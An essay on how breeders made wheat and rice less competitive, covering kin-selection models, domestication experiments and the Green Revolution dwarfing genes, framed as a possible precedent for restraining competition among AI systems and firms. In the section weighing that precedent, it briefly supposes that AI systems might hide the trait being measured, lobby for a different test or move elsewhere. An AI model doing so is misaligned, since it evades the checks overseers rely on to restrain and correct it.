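# Breeding crops to compete less, and what it suggests about restraining competition among AI systems and firms

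## Why the best plant does not make the best field

Plants in a dense crop compete with their neighbours for light, water and nutrients, mostly by growing taller stems, broader leaves and longer roots. Past a certain point, growing more stem and root leaves less material for grain. Many of the cereals that breeders released in the second half of the twentieth century compete less than the varieties they replaced. The best known are the short wheats and rices of the Green Revolution, the jump in harvests that began in the 1960s. The crop ecologist R. Ford Denison, in *Beyond Red Queen Breeding*, credits them with doubling what wheat and rice could yield without pests.

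*Symmetric response to competition in binary mixtures of cultivars* (Cossani and Sadras, 2021) reports a field trial in South Australia that included Halberd, a tall wheat from 1969, and Scepter, a shorter one from 2015. Each was grown in its own plots and in plots where the two alternated by row. Among the four wheats in the trial, yield when grown alone rose with each year of release by about 0.61% of the newest variety's yield, or roughly 28% over the 46 years between Halberd and Scepter. In the shared plots, Scepter yielded 13% less grain than it did alone, and Halberd yielded 17% more. If Scepter's yield alone is set at 100, the trend line puts Halberd's at about 72, so these are rough figures. In the shared plots, Halberd rises to about 84 and Scepter falls to 87, which removes nearly all of the lead that breeders built over those five decades.

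The plant ecologist Jacob Weiner (2019) points out in *Looking in the Wrong Direction for Higher-Yielding Crop Genotypes* that a tall plant yields more than its shorter neighbors when they compete for light, but the field yields most when every plant is short.

"Best" can refer to how well a plant does against its neighbours or to how much grain a hectare gives. Farmers today care about grain per hectare, and Weiner (2003) notes that yield belongs to a population of plants, not to any one of them. According to *Evolutionary and ecological perspectives on the wheat phenotype* (Sadras, 2021), people measured yield as seed harvested per seed sown from the beginning of farming to the end of the eighteenth century, and small-grain crops in Europe in the 1770s returned between four and seven seeds for each one sown. A farmer who measures yield this way will prefer a tall, spreading plant with a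 lot of root, since it returns the most for its seed. As land grew scarce, farmers began to measure grain per hectare, which gave them a reason to want a different plant.

### Selection, height and the shared bill

A variety is a named type of crop whose seed grows into plants like the parents. Wheat, barley and rice mostly fertilise themselves, so the plants of one variety are almost identical genetically. A field of one variety, such as Scepter, is a pure stand. A field where two varieties, such as Scepter and Halberd, grow together, in alternate rows or from blended seed, is a mixture. Ordinary cereal farming uses pure stands. *Natural Selection Towards Wild-Type in Composite Cross Populations of Winter Wheat* describes farms where large blocks of each crop have a single genotype and are therefore vulnerable to disease.

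Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help a plant leave more offspring become more common over generations. In an untended wheat stand with plants of different heights, the tall ones shade the rest, set more seed, and make up a larger share of the next year's plants. Biologists call this success fitness, but the term covers only reproduction, so a very fit wheat plant can be a very poor crop.

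In artificial selection, a person decides which plants supply the seed. Denison gives the example of seed scattering. Wild plants that scattered their seed left more descendants, but early farmers could harvest and resow only the seed that stayed on the plant, so crops came to hold on to it. Such a plant would do badly in the wild, where nobody gathers and sows its seed.

Growing taller can help a single plant while reducing the output of the whole stand. This is usually called a tragedy of the commons, in which each individual gains by competing harder but all end up with less. *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops* (Biernaskie, 2022) explains that a taller plant gets more light and shades its neighbours, so a group's output falls as its average competitiveness rises. If every plant in a field adds ten centimetres of stem, none catches more light than before, but each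 has had to grow the extra straw. No plant gains by staying short, because its taller neighbours would shade it. Soil water works in much the same way. Denison notes that a plant that leaves some water for later in the season will usually lose it to a neighbour, although a whole field that left some would have it when the grain was forming.

Tall cereals have another drawback besides shading. Their stems fall over in wind or rain or under the weight of their own ears, which farmers call lodging. Fertiliser makes this worse, because well-fed wheat carries a heavier ear on a long stem. A shorter stem is steadier. It also takes less material to build, which raises the harvest index, the share of a crop's above-ground weight that is grain. A field with ten tonnes of growth per hectare and four tonnes of grain has a harvest index of 0.4. If five of the same ten tonnes are grain, the index is 0.5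 and the farmer has a quarter more to sell. *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars Support Predictions* attributes the higher yields of newer crop varieties mainly to this kind of shift towards grain. In Cossani and Sadras's wheats, however, the newer ones had both a higher harvest index and more total growth.

The successful wheats are semi-dwarfs, which a dwarfing gene makes shorter but not extremely short. *Plant height and yield components* (Flintham and Gale, 1998) reports trials at four sites in which plants between 70 and 100 centimetres tall gave the highest grain yields.

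### How breeders make a variety

To breed a new wheat, the breeder crosses two varieties by putting pollen from one on the flowers of the other, usually because each parent has a trait the other lacks. The first generation, the F1, are all alike because each plant has one set of genes from each uniform parent. Their offspring, the F2, are all different because the parents' genes have reshuffled. From then on the plants fertilise themselves, and in each generation half of the remaining mixed gene pairs settle into one form or the other. About half of the genes on which the parents differed are still mixed in the F2, and this falls to about 3% by the F6. Each surviving family is then a nearly uniform line, and a line that does well enough can go on sale as a variety.

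Breeders discard almost all of their candidate plants, and the order in which they apply their selection criteria matters. *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency* (Vain, Semchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Breeders first judge single plants on yield and on traits such as disease resistance and harvest index. They then grow plants in groups but still select individuals. The yield of a whole plot becomes one of the main criteria only in the later stages.

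There are two good practical reasons for this. First, a single plant in a crowded row produces far too little seed to sow a plot. The recommended density in Estonia, where Vain and colleagues work, is 500 germinating seeds per square metre, so even a two-square-metre plot needs a thousand. Their project spent two years multiplying seed before they could sow one small plot of each of their 38 oat and barley crosses. Second, an early-generation plot would be a mixture anyway, so breeders could learn little about any one plant from the plot's yield.

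Judging individual plants goes wrong in two ways, depending on the spacing. Plants that stand far apart hardly interact, so the breeder cannot see which of them would crowd their neighbours. When plants stand close together, the ones that look best are often those that have taken light and soil from the plants next to them. Weiner complains that early screening tends to pick out "selfish" plants for this reason. A short F2 plant among tall siblings looks feeble, so the breeder discards it, even though its descendants might have made the best field in the programme.

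The plot stage corrects for some of this. Every plant in a plot of one line has neighbours as competitive as itself, so tall, leafy, thick-rooted plants use resources on those traits and gain no advantage over their neighbours. A breeder who ranks plots by grain per hectare therefore selects against wasteful competition without having to think about it. Maize breeders do something similar when they plant identical hybrids in dense rows and then in larger plots. *Increasing plant group productivity through latent genetic variation for cooperation* credits that practice with smaller tassels, more upright leaves and fewer side shoots, all of which help the stand. But the plots only include lines that got through the earlier rounds.

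### The claim, and what a precedent is worth

One argument drawn from this history is that breeders raised yields largely by undoing competitive traits, meaning features such as height or root mass that gain a plant resources mainly at its neighbours' expense. On this view, they could do so because they stood outside the competition. A breeder decides which seed to sow, and can favour a plant that would lose to its neighbours if left alone. Designed restraint is a cut in competitive effort that an outsider imposes in this way. On the same view, wheat offers a precedent for it elsewhere, for instance among AI systems or firms that wear each other down.

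Weiner thinks breeders are unlikely to find many new changes that help both the individual plant and the stand, because natural selection has had millions of years to find them. But selection will not have kept changes that help the stand and hurt the individual, so breeders can still use those. Short stems are the best-documented case. Weiner allows for exceptions, such as an input that wild plants never had, and Denison adds the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide. It was below 300 parts per million for most of the time crops' ancestors were evolving and has since passed 400. Modelling suggests that adapting photosynthesis to this change might add about 3%, which is small next to the doubling from the Green Revolution but means that reducing competition is not the only way to increase the harvest.

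It is easier to show that modern wheats compete less than to show how much of their yield comes from competing less. Cossani and Sadras rely on a symmetry in their results. The old wheats gained about as much from a modern neighbour as the modern wheats lost to an old one, which is what one would expect if yield rose as competitive ability fell. This is good evidence, though it comes from four varieties at two sites in a single season. But a short stem also takes fewer resources to grow and is less likely to fall over, and both would help a field even if plants never shaded one another.

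Breeders shortened their cereals mainly to stop lodging under heavier fertiliser, and the plants became less competitive as a side effect. The Australian agronomist C. M. Donald did argue in the 1960s that the ideal plant for a uniform crop would be a weak competitor. But according to Vain and colleagues, breeders were lukewarm about the idea because they associated weak competitors with weak plants. "Undoing competitive traits" therefore describes what happened to the plants better than what breeders were trying to do. Because this success was unplanned, it is weaker evidence that people could achieve another one deliberately.

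Biologists also disagree about how to describe the plants this breeding produced. Weiner calls high-yielding crops "impaired" and says most would die out within a few generations if they had to reproduce among weeds without help. Biernaskie objects to such language because he sees short wheat as finely adapted to an unusual setting, where its neighbours share its genes. They agree on the facts, and as a precedent for restraining AI systems and firms their views amount to much the same thing, because on either one the restrained plant does well for as long as somebody maintains the conditions that suit it.

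The wheat case shows at least that designed restraint is possible. Natural selection had shaped wheat for competition, but breeders made the plants compete less, and the group produced more. This worked under particular conditions. The farmer sows one variety, so no tall neighbour exploits the short plants. The farmer also keeps the weeds down, and Cossani and Sadras warn that less competitive wheats need stricter weed control than their predecessors. The breeder can weigh the grain from every plot, discard the failures with little loss, and try again next year. Unlike wheat plants, firms and AI systems might be able to hide the trait being measured, lobby for a different test or move elsewhere.

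We cannot learn from one success how often such conditions hold elsewhere, or how large the gain would be where they hold only in part. Nor can we learn whether a given contest is wasteful, since that depends on who is judging and what they want. Weiner remarks that a field left to its weeds will grow about as much plant matter as a field of crops. The weedy field is worse only for someone who wants grain.

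## How competition for light makes plants taller than the field needs

Light reaches a crop mostly from above, so a plant whose leaves sit a little higher than its neighbour's catches the light first and shades the neighbour. The shaded plant makes less sugar, grows more slowly and falls further behind in height. A height difference of a few centimetres early in the season can lead to a large difference in seed by harvest.

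Wheat plants also react to neighbours directly. Leaves absorb most red light but reflect or let through much of the far-red, which lies at the edge of what people can see. Light coming off or through other leaves therefore contains less red, and many plants respond by stretching, which biologists call shade avoidance. In *A genome‐wide analysis suggests pleiotropic effects of Green Revolution genes*, Colombo, Montazeaud and colleagues grew 180 durum (pasta) wheats, from wild plants to modern varieties, under both red-rich and red-poor light. The seedlings grew taller in the red-poor light, which imitated shade, and the response did not differ detectably among the wheats.

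A stem catches little light itself, and a taller one needs more material both to reach higher and to stay upright. The plant has to build the stem's whole length, but the light it gains from being tall depends on how far it rises above its neighbours.

University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants* traces competition for height through several rounds, using an example by the ecologist Farrior. In a community of short plants, a slightly taller type gets extra light and spreads. Once it has taken over, each plant catches the same light as its short predecessors did but has more stem to build, and a still taller type can invade. In the simplest version, height keeps increasing until the plants have nothing left for reproduction. If each plant keeps part of the resource to itself whatever its neighbours do, height increases stop earlier, while the plants still set seed.

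A single plant cannot escape this competition by staying short. A short wheat plant among tall ones grows less stem, but it loses more from shading than it saves.

### A model of the race

Biernaskie puts this into a formula that he takes from Steven Frank, an evolutionary theorist who used it in the 1990s in work on parasites and early cells. Each plant has a competitiveness x between 0 and 1, which one can think of as how much it puts into outdoing its neighbours. The average competitiveness of its group, counting the plant itself, is y. The plant's seed output is then

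w = (x/y)(1 − y)

The first part, x/y, is the plant's share of what the group produces. A plant 20% more competitive than average takes a share 20% larger than average. The second part, 1 − y, is the group's productivity, which falls as the average plant competes harder.

If ten plants are all at 0.5, each has an average share and produces 0.50. If one of them moves to 0.6, the group average rises only to 0.51, because the other nine have not changed. The plant that moved now produces (0.6/0.51) × 0.49, or about 0.58, a gain of 0.08. Its neighbours fall to about 0.48 each, and average production drops from 0.50 to 0.49.

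If the other nine then follow it to 0.6, all ten produce 0.40, which is less than the first plant produced at the start. None of the ten would gain by going back alone. In the original group at 0.5, a plant that dropped to 0.4 would produce about 0.42, while each neighbour's production would rise to about 0.52.

The climb does end, and one can calculate where. Multiplied out, the formula is w = x/y − x. Suppose the whole population sits at some level z and one plant is very slightly more competitive. Raising x while y stays put increases the plant's output at a rate of 1/z − 1, which is the private gain. Raising y while x stays put lowers its output at a rate of 1/z, which is the loss from living in a more competitive group. How much y rises along with x depends on how far the neighbours resemble the plant. That is what relatedness, R, measures: 1 if the whole group shares the plant's trait,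 and close to 0 if the plant is one unusual individual in a large crowd. The net effect on the plant is

(1/z − 1) − R/z = (1 − z − R)/z

This is positive when z is below 1 − R, so more competitive plants spread, and negative when z is above 1 − R, so they decline. Selection therefore settles at z* = 1 − R, where no slightly different plant does better. Each plant then produces 1 − z* = R.

| Relatedness R | What a group of ten would look like | Stable competitiveness z* | Seed output per plant |
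|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ten unrelated plants | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | neighbours fairly alike (relatedness about 0.44, leaving out the plant itself) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | ten identical plants | 0 | 1 |

R is 0.1 in the first row, not 0, because each plant makes up a tenth of its group. The ten plants produce a tenth of what they could have produced together, and none of them can gain by changing alone. A plant that moves from 0.9 to 0.8 gets 0.099, slightly less than before, and so does a plant that moves up to 1.

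In the earlier example, raising a plant's competitiveness from 0.5 to 0.6 greatly increased its output because its neighbours' competitiveness stayed the same. In the second row, R = 0.5, so a plant with above-average competitiveness tends to have above-average neighbours too. When the plant is at 0.6, its group averages about 0.55, and the plant produces 0.49, which is less than 0.50.

When all the plants are identical, the share x/y is always 1 and the output is 1 − x, so any cut in competitiveness raises output. Competitiveness is on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is whatever level gives the group the highest output, so a stable value of 0 does not mean that the best wheat has no stem.

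In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), Frank also describes this balance as one between selection within groups and selection among them. Selection within groups favours the plant that takes more than its neighbours. Selection among groups always favours restraint, because a group's success falls as its average competitiveness rises. Higher relatedness gives more weight to selection among groups, since most of the differences then lie between groups. Selection within groups also weakens as everyone becomes more competitive, because there is less left to take. That is why even unrelated plants stop at 0.9 in the model rather than 1.

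### Hamilton's rule and the meaning of relatedness

In the 1960s, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the general condition under which natural selection favours a trait that lowers its bearer's fitness by c and raises its neighbours' fitness by b. The condition is rb − c > 0, where r is the relatedness between the bearer and its neighbours, excluding the bearer itself. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule.

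The plant that drops from 0.5 to 0.4 loses about 0.084 of its own output, and its nine neighbours gain about 0.184 between them. Selection favours the drop if r × 0.184 is more than 0.084, that is, if r is above about 0.46. For a much smaller drop, the threshold is the 0.44 in the table.

Relatedness (r) in this theory does not have to come from family ties. Frank, in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons* (2011), calls r a "behavioral association" between group members and notes that some authors object to the word "kin" in kin selection. The plants do not have to recognise one another either. A dwarfing gene shortens a wheat plant whatever grows next to it, and in a pure stand the neighbours carry the same gene because the farmer sowed uniform seed.

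Donald described his weakly competing ideal wheat as "almost diametrically opposed to natural selection". Biernaskie replies that natural selection can itself favour weak competitors if relatedness is high enough, and in the model he is right. The theory explains why a short plant is the right choice for a uniform field. But a field of identical wheat has no differences for selection to work on from one season to the next, so a breeder still has to compare such fields and decide which seed to keep.

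### What the model leaves out

Biernaskie assumes that the plants grow densely and that each interacts with a constant number of neighbours. He also assumes that a plant's competitiveness differs only slightly from the population's, so the result applies more to gradual increases in competitiveness than to a single large mutation such as a dwarfing gene. For convenience, the formula has productivity fall linearly as competitiveness rises. The predicted levels are best read as a ranking, with less wasted growth where plants are more closely related.

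The model also assumes that seeds from a productive group do not compete with one another for space. In a wild population, many seeds fall close to the parent. A plant that holds back may help its relatives set more seed, but the seedlings may then crowd each other out the next spring, which can cancel the benefit of restraint. Biernaskie thinks the assumption is reasonable for plants whose seed travels well, and for crops and breeding plots, where people harvest the seed and spread it again.

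The formula also leaves out where each plant stands in the field. Game-theoretic models of plant height generally predict one stable height for the whole population, although most natural vegetation contains a mix of heights. Xiao, Chen and Wang (2007) point out in *Does the ESS height of plant population still exist* that the earlier models ignored each plant's position and which neighbours it touches, and they built a model that includes both. A cereal field with one variety in even rows is much closer to what the earlier models assume than a meadow is.

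In *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024), Frank adds timing to the formula by writing the output as (x/y)(1 − y)^s, where s is how long groups compete with each other relative to how long individuals compete inside them. The same method of solving then gives a stable level of (1 − R)/(1 − R + sR). At R = 0.5, competitiveness settles at 0.5 when s is 1, at 0.25 when s is 3, and at 0.75 when s is one third. The competitiveness of a mixed crop therefore depends partly on how many seasons its plants compete within a field before anyone compares one field with another.

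Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, argues that limiting the opportunities to compete can produce restraint, as relatedness does. His example is how cells make eggs and sperm. Each chromosome has an equal chance of being passed on, so it can gain only if the whole organism does well. In the plant model, this amounts to fixing every share at 1. A breeder who took the same number of seeds from every plant in a mixed stand would come close to this, since a tall plant would gain nothing by shading the plant beside it.

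### Early farming made the race worse

Tall old wheats seem to have inherited some of their competitiveness from wild plants. Golan (2022), in *Exploring the trade‐off between individual fitness and community performance*, traces the competitiveness of wheat to natural selection before domestication. Preece, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Fertile Crescent crop progenitors gained a competitive advantage from large seedlings*, compared wild grasses from the region where farming began and found that the ancestors of crops germinated faster and more reliably than species that nobody domesticated. But newer experiments suggest that cultivation then added a good deal more competitiveness.

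*Evolution of competitiveness during wheat domestication* (Shan, Gómez-Fernández and Evers, 2026) reports two experiments, each with computer simulations. The first covered three separate domestications of wheat. In all three, the landraces, the traditional types that farmers kept before modern breeding, competed more strongly than their wild relatives. The second compared wild, landrace and modern durum wheats. Competitiveness rose early in domestication, and modern breeding reversed the rise.

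*Domestication effects on wheat morphology and production*, a doctoral thesis by Shan (2023), includes an earlier version of the first experiment. Shan put one plant in the middle of a pot and surrounded it with 0, 1, 4, 9 or 21 plants of its wild or domesticated counterpart. Nine neighbours correspond to about 400 plants per square metre, a typical density for intensive wheat. With more neighbours, both kinds grew less above ground than plants of the same kind grown alone, but the wild plants' growth fell more steeply. Across the three pairs, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in ninety such experiments. Some wild plants with 21 neighbours never produced more than a single stem.

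The team worked out which features mattered with the help of a functional-structural plant model, a program that builds virtual plants from leaves and stems and calculates how much light each catches. The thesis version covered only the parts above ground and still reproduced the main result. Shan concludes that the advantage came from competition between shoots. The simulation shows that differences in the shoots are enough to produce the result, but it cannot rule out a contribution from roots.

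According to the 2026 paper, the landraces competed better because they had larger, more erect leaves and a main shoot that dominated the side shoots more. The University of Sheffield's statement on the study, *Early farming unintentionally bred highly competitive "warrior" wheat, study finds*, describes the steep angle of the leaves as the most influential trait, because it let young plants rise above their neighbours. In maize, however, upright leaves are considered good for the stand. The effect of leaf angle probably depends on the rest of the plant. A steep angle adds height to a young plant with large leaves, while small upright leaves in a tall, crowded canopy let light through to the leaves below. In the simulations, modern durum wheats compete less because they have smaller leaves and shorter internodes, the stretches of stem between leaf joints.

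The pot experiment has limits. In the thesis version, one line represented each species, chosen because its size was close to the average, so the odds quoted above apply to six lines of wheat and not to whole species. No wild plant grew among wild neighbours, which makes it hard to tell whether a plant tolerated crowding or just had less aggressive neighbours. Shan also ended the experiment when most of the ears had emerged, before there was any grain to weigh, so the only yields come from the simulated plants.

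Lemoine, Violle and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the impact of domestication on competitive ability in durum wheat*, tested many more lines: 10 wild emmers, 10 early domesticated emmers, 10 durum landraces and 9 modern durums. They grew each plant in an outdoor pot in Montpellier, either alone or with four neighbours, all of the same tall durum wheat, which they expected to be a strong competitor. All three domesticated groups lost less growth to these neighbours than the wild wheats did, which supports the first half of the story.

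It supports the second half less well, because the modern durums also held up better than the wild plants. The two studies can both be right if breeders reduced competitiveness from its peak but not back to the wild level. The studies also measured different things. Lemoine and colleagues recorded how much a plant suffers from its neighbours, not how much it takes from them, and they weighed the plants at the end of leafy growth, when the shorter stems of modern wheats had probably not yet had their full effect. Field evidence points towards a reversal. *Nitrogen uptake and nitrogen fertilizer recovery in old and modern wheat genotypes* describes how Italian breeders cut the height of durum wheat over about 70 years, partly with dwarfing genes, and so made it a poorer competitor against weeds.

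*Dryland Wheat Domestication Changed the Development of Aboveground Architecture* takes a different view of the early stage, treating primitive wheats as strong individual competitors because they have large root systems and many side shoots. It bases that judgement on the shape of the plants, whereas Shan and Lemoine tested plants in competition with each other. Still, a wheat can become more competitive above ground while losing some of its competitiveness below.

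None of this had to be intentional. Domestication was slow. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* reports that larger grains appear at sites from as early as 9700–8700 BCE, while ears that keep their seed became dominant only between about 7500 and 6300 BCE. Bigger seeds usually produce bigger seedlings, which have a head start in competing for light. This competition may have helped to enlarge the grain, although Shan and colleagues treat that link as unproven.

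The model suggests how early farming could have had this effect. When a farmer harvests a mixed field, pools the grain and sows some of it the next year, each plant's share of the next crop is proportional to its seed output. The plants that shaded their neighbours contribute the most seed, and nobody compares yields between fields often enough to select against them. Like modern breeders, these farmers stood outside the competition. They controlled the seed for well over a thousand years, and the crop still became more competitive.

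## How dwarfing genes raised wheat and rice yields

In the 1950s and 1960s, breeders made wheat and rice less competitive by introducing a few genes for short stems. They took the genes from old East Asian varieties and crossed them into the taller varieties that farmers grew in Mexico, South Asia and the Philippines.

### Short wheat in Mexico

In 1935, the Japanese scientist Gonjoro Inazuka crossed a short local wheat with two American varieties to produce Norin 10, according to CIMMYT, the international wheat and maize research centre in Mexico. S. C. Salmon, a geneticist with the American occupation army in Japan, sent seeds of it in 1946 to Orville Vogel, a breeder at Washington State (Hargrove and Coffman, 2006, *Breeding History*). Vogel wanted shorter straw to keep the plants from falling over, according to the farm news site AGDAILY. He crossed Norin 10 with a local favourite, Brevor,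 and the resulting semi-dwarf, Gaines, reached farmers in 1961.

The American breeder Norman Borlaug was working on the same problem in Mexico, in a programme that the Rockefeller Foundation started with the Mexican government in 1943. In his lecture *Wheat Breeding and its Impact on World Food Supply*, Borlaug (1968) says that when he began, the average yield was 750 kilos of grain per hectare, farmers used no fertiliser, and rust, a fungal disease, could ruin a whole region's crop. His team bred rust-resistant wheats and worked out how much nitrogen to apply. By 1948 they could see that lodging would limit the gains from fertiliser. Even their best tall wheats never yielded more than 4.5 tonnes per hectare on farms, because they fell over when a farmer applied 80 kilos of nitrogen or more.

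For five years Borlaug knew he needed shorter wheat but could not find a usable source. In 1953, Vogel sent him a few seeds from a cross between Norin 10 and Brevor. Rust killed the plants in the first attempt to cross them with Mexican wheats, but a second attempt in 1955 worked. The team grew two generations a year, one near sea level in the north-west and one in the mountains near Toluca, so a new variety took at most about three and a half years. The first two semi-dwarfs went to farmers in 1961, and the best growers were soon harvesting five to eight tonnes per hectare.

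Borlaug's figures for the whole country show how much had already happened by then.

| Year | Average wheat yield in Mexico (kg per hectare) | Nitrogen recommended (kg per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 750 | none |
| 1950 | 900 | 40 |
| 1958 | 1,592 | 80–100 |
| 1962 | 1,800 | 80–100 for tall wheat |
| 1964 | 2,600 | 120–140 for semi-dwarfs |
| 1967 | 2,790 | 120–140 for semi-dwarfs |

He dates the semi-dwarfs' first effect on national production to 1963. By 1962 the average yield had already risen by 1,050 kilos, just over half of the total rise to 1967. So the first half of the Mexican gain came from tall wheat with better disease resistance and some fertiliser, and short stems can explain at most the second half.

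The new wheats spread quickly in South Asia. Farmers in West Pakistan and India planted about 25 acres of them in the 1964–65 season and about nine million acres three years later. In his Nobel lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, Borlaug (1970) reports that Mexican varieties or their descendants covered 55% of Pakistan's wheat land and 35% of India's by 1969–70. From 1965 to 1970, the wheat harvest grew from 4.6 to 8.4 million tonnes in Pakistan and from 12.3 to 20.0 million in India, even though 1965 had been a record year in both countries.

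### IR8

Rice followed a few years later. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines in 1960, and its first breeder, Peter Jennings, made 38 crosses in late 1962. The eighth crossed Peta, a tall, vigorous Indonesian rice, with Dee-geo-woo-gen, a short rice from Taiwan. According to Hargrove and Coffman, the cross gave 130 seeds, which all grew into tall plants. Their roughly 10,000 offspring included three tall plants for every short one.

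Jennings concluded from that ratio that a single gene made the plants short, and that a plant had to inherit the short version from both parents. Aquino and Jennings (1966), in *Inheritance and Significance of Dwarfism in an Indica Rice Variety*, reached the same conclusion about another Taiwanese rice, Taichung Native 1, which descends from Dee-geo-woo-gen. They also found that the gene was not associated with sterility or abnormal grain. American breeders had tried to make short rice by irradiating seeds, but their plants were largely sterile.

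The IRRI team discarded the tall and late-maturing plants. From the third generation, Jennings's colleague Henry Beachell chose 298 plants and sowed the seed of each in its own row. One plant from row 288 became IR8. Its stems were 90 to 100 centimetres long, compared with 150 to 180 for Peta, according to *Genetic Performance of the Semidwarfing Allele sd1*.

In fertiliser trials in the 1966 dry season, IR8 averaged 9.4 tonnes per hectare, when the average Philippine farm harvested about one. President Ferdinand Marcos visited the plots, where IR8 grew next to Peta, and asked, "Do you mean that little rice can out-produce our vigorous Philippine varieties?" IRRI released IR8 that November, although the grain was chalky, broke during milling and hardened as it cooled after cooking. By 2000, according to the World Food Prize, which Borlaug founded, farmers in Asia grew the new wheats on 84%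 of their wheat land and the new rices on 74% of their rice land.

### What the genes do

The wheat and rice genes both act on gibberellin, a hormone that makes stems grow longer, though they do so in different ways.

Wheat makes proteins that hold back the growth of its stem. In a tall plant, the hormone gibberellin causes the plant to break these proteins down, and the stem lengthens. Peng and colleagues (1999), in *'Green revolution' genes encode mutant gibberellin response modulators*, traced the short wheats to altered versions of either of two "reduced height" genes, Rht-B1 and Rht-D1, which reduce the plant's response to gibberellin. *Understanding Omics Driven Plant Improvement and de novo Crop Domestication* summarises the likely mechanism. A single-letter change puts a stop signal early in the gene. The cell probably starts reading again a little further on and makes a shortened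 protein without the section through which gibberellin acts. This protein survives even when gibberellin is present, so it continues to hold back the stem. Researchers did not find the altered proteins until much later, as reported in Seed World's *Molecular Basis for Green Revolution Discovered* (2021).

Short rice has the opposite fault. Its proteins respond normally to gibberellin, but it makes too little of the hormone. The gene responsible, SD1 (for "semi-dwarf"), carries the instructions for an enzyme that works near the end of gibberellin production. *Both semi-dwarf and photoperiod-insensitive traits in rice were important for the Green Revolution* (Wu, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dee-geo-woo-gen and IR8 are missing 383 DNA letters from this gene and that the enzyme does not work. In short rices with other faults in the same gene, the substance that the enzyme should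 convert builds up and the stem contains less active gibberellin. Adding gibberellin restores the height of such rice, but short wheat responds only weakly because it does not lack the hormone.

Rice has several enzymes of this kind, each working in different parts of the plant. According to *Stacked mutations in wheat homologues of rice SEMI-DWARF1*, this is why losing one of them has limited side effects. The stem shortens, but the grains stay the same size. The altered wheat proteins have wider effects. *Molecular characteristics and regulatory effects of dwarfing Rht genes in Triticum aestivum* lists lighter grains and a shorter coleoptile, the sheath that protects a seedling's first leaf as it grows up through the soil. Not all of the effects make the plant less competitive. Lorenzo (2025), in *Unearthing a legacy from the green revolution*, discusses evidence that one of the two wheat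 genes gives modern varieties larger roots.

Wu and colleagues also traced the deletion in the rice gene to a wild rice from southern China. It seems to have passed into local crops, which migrants brought to Taiwan between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Natural selection had therefore not completely removed the version of the gene that makes plants short, even though short plants usually lose to tall ones.

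### From a shorter stem to more grain

A cereal's stem lengthens in the same weeks as its ear develops, and both draw on the same supply of sugars. When the stem takes less, the ear can support more grains. The field in the earlier example produced ten tonnes of growth, four of them grain. If its stems also weighed four tonnes, making them a fifth shorter and lighter would free 0.8 tonnes. If all of that went to the ears, the harvest would rise by 20%.

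Dwarfing genes also keep the crop upright. When a tall rice plant falls over, photosynthesis stops and the grain rots in the water or rats eat it. In wheat, heavy nitrogen fertiliser makes the stems grow too long, and the dwarfing genes prevent this (Thomas 2017, *Novel Rht-1 dwarfing genes*). Farmers can therefore apply more fertiliser to short wheat and keep it standing.

In 1966, researchers at an agricultural university in Uttar Pradesh, India, compared C306, one of the best tall Indian wheats, with the Mexican semi-dwarfs Sonora 64 and Lerma Rojo 64 at several rates of nitrogen. C306 reached its highest yield, about 3.5 tonnes per hectare, with 50 kilos of nitrogen, and more fertiliser added nothing because the crop fell over. The semi-dwarfs' yields were still rising at 160 kilos. Borlaug put the semi-dwarfs' yield under intensive management at two to two and a half times that of the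 best tall varieties. In IRRI's 1966 rice trials, the yield of the semi-dwarf IR8 rose as nitrogen increased, while that of the tall variety Peta fell.

The fairest test of a dwarfing gene would compare two lines that are almost identical apart from that gene, at both low and high nitrogen. The varieties in the Indian trial differed in much more than height. Borlaug noticed that the Norin 10 crosses had also brought in genes for more side shoots per plant and more fertile flowers per ear, and he thought some of these might lie close to the dwarfing genes. These additional genes account for part of the semi-dwarfs' lead in his figures.

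Jennings's experiment at IRRI avoids some of this difficulty. He used bamboo sticks to hold up plants of two tall rices, Peta and MTU-15, so they could not lodge. The supported plants yielded essentially as much as the lodging-resistant varieties and responded well to nitrogen. Without the sticks, nitrogen reduced their yield. Robert Chandler, IRRI's first director, later wrote that this proved "lodging per se was the primary cause of low yields" in traditional tropical rice under modern management.

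Propped-up Peta lost little yield from its long stem and long, drooping leaves, which is evidence against the view that short rices succeeded mainly by putting less growth into stem or shading each other less. But Jennings did this work in IRRI's first three years, so he compared Peta with older lodging-resistant rices, and IR8 might have outyielded propped-up Peta. Even so, the experiment suggests that tall rice lost yield under heavy fertiliser mostly by falling over.

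### Dividing the gain

The yield advantage of semi-dwarf wheats shrinks as the comparison becomes fairer. In Pakistan's 1968 harvest, they covered about 20% of the wheat land and supplied about 43% of the grain, or roughly three times as much per hectare as other wheats. The shares in India were similar. But the farmers who grew them also used more fertiliser and new methods, and the gains came mostly from irrigated land. In the trials against the best tall wheats, the semi-dwarfs yielded two to two and a half times as much. *Molecular characteristics and regulatory effects of dwarfing Rht genes in Triticum aestivum* reports that the two dwarfing genes themselves increase yields by an average of 5 to 25% and make plants about 20% shorter.

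Fertiliser accounts for a large part of the difference. In the Bajío, a region of central Mexico with very poor soil, Borlaug's team found unfertilised plots that yielded only 180 kilos per hectare. The best fertiliser treatment raised this to 4,200 kilos with the earlier, tall wheats. Borlaug estimated that semi-dwarfs would have yielded 6,500 kilos or more on the same plots. By those figures, nearly two-thirds of the possible gain came from fertilising tall wheat. This was an extreme case, and the last figure is an estimate by the man who bred the semi-dwarfs, but it is plausible that fertiliser mattered more than dwarfing on such exhausted land.

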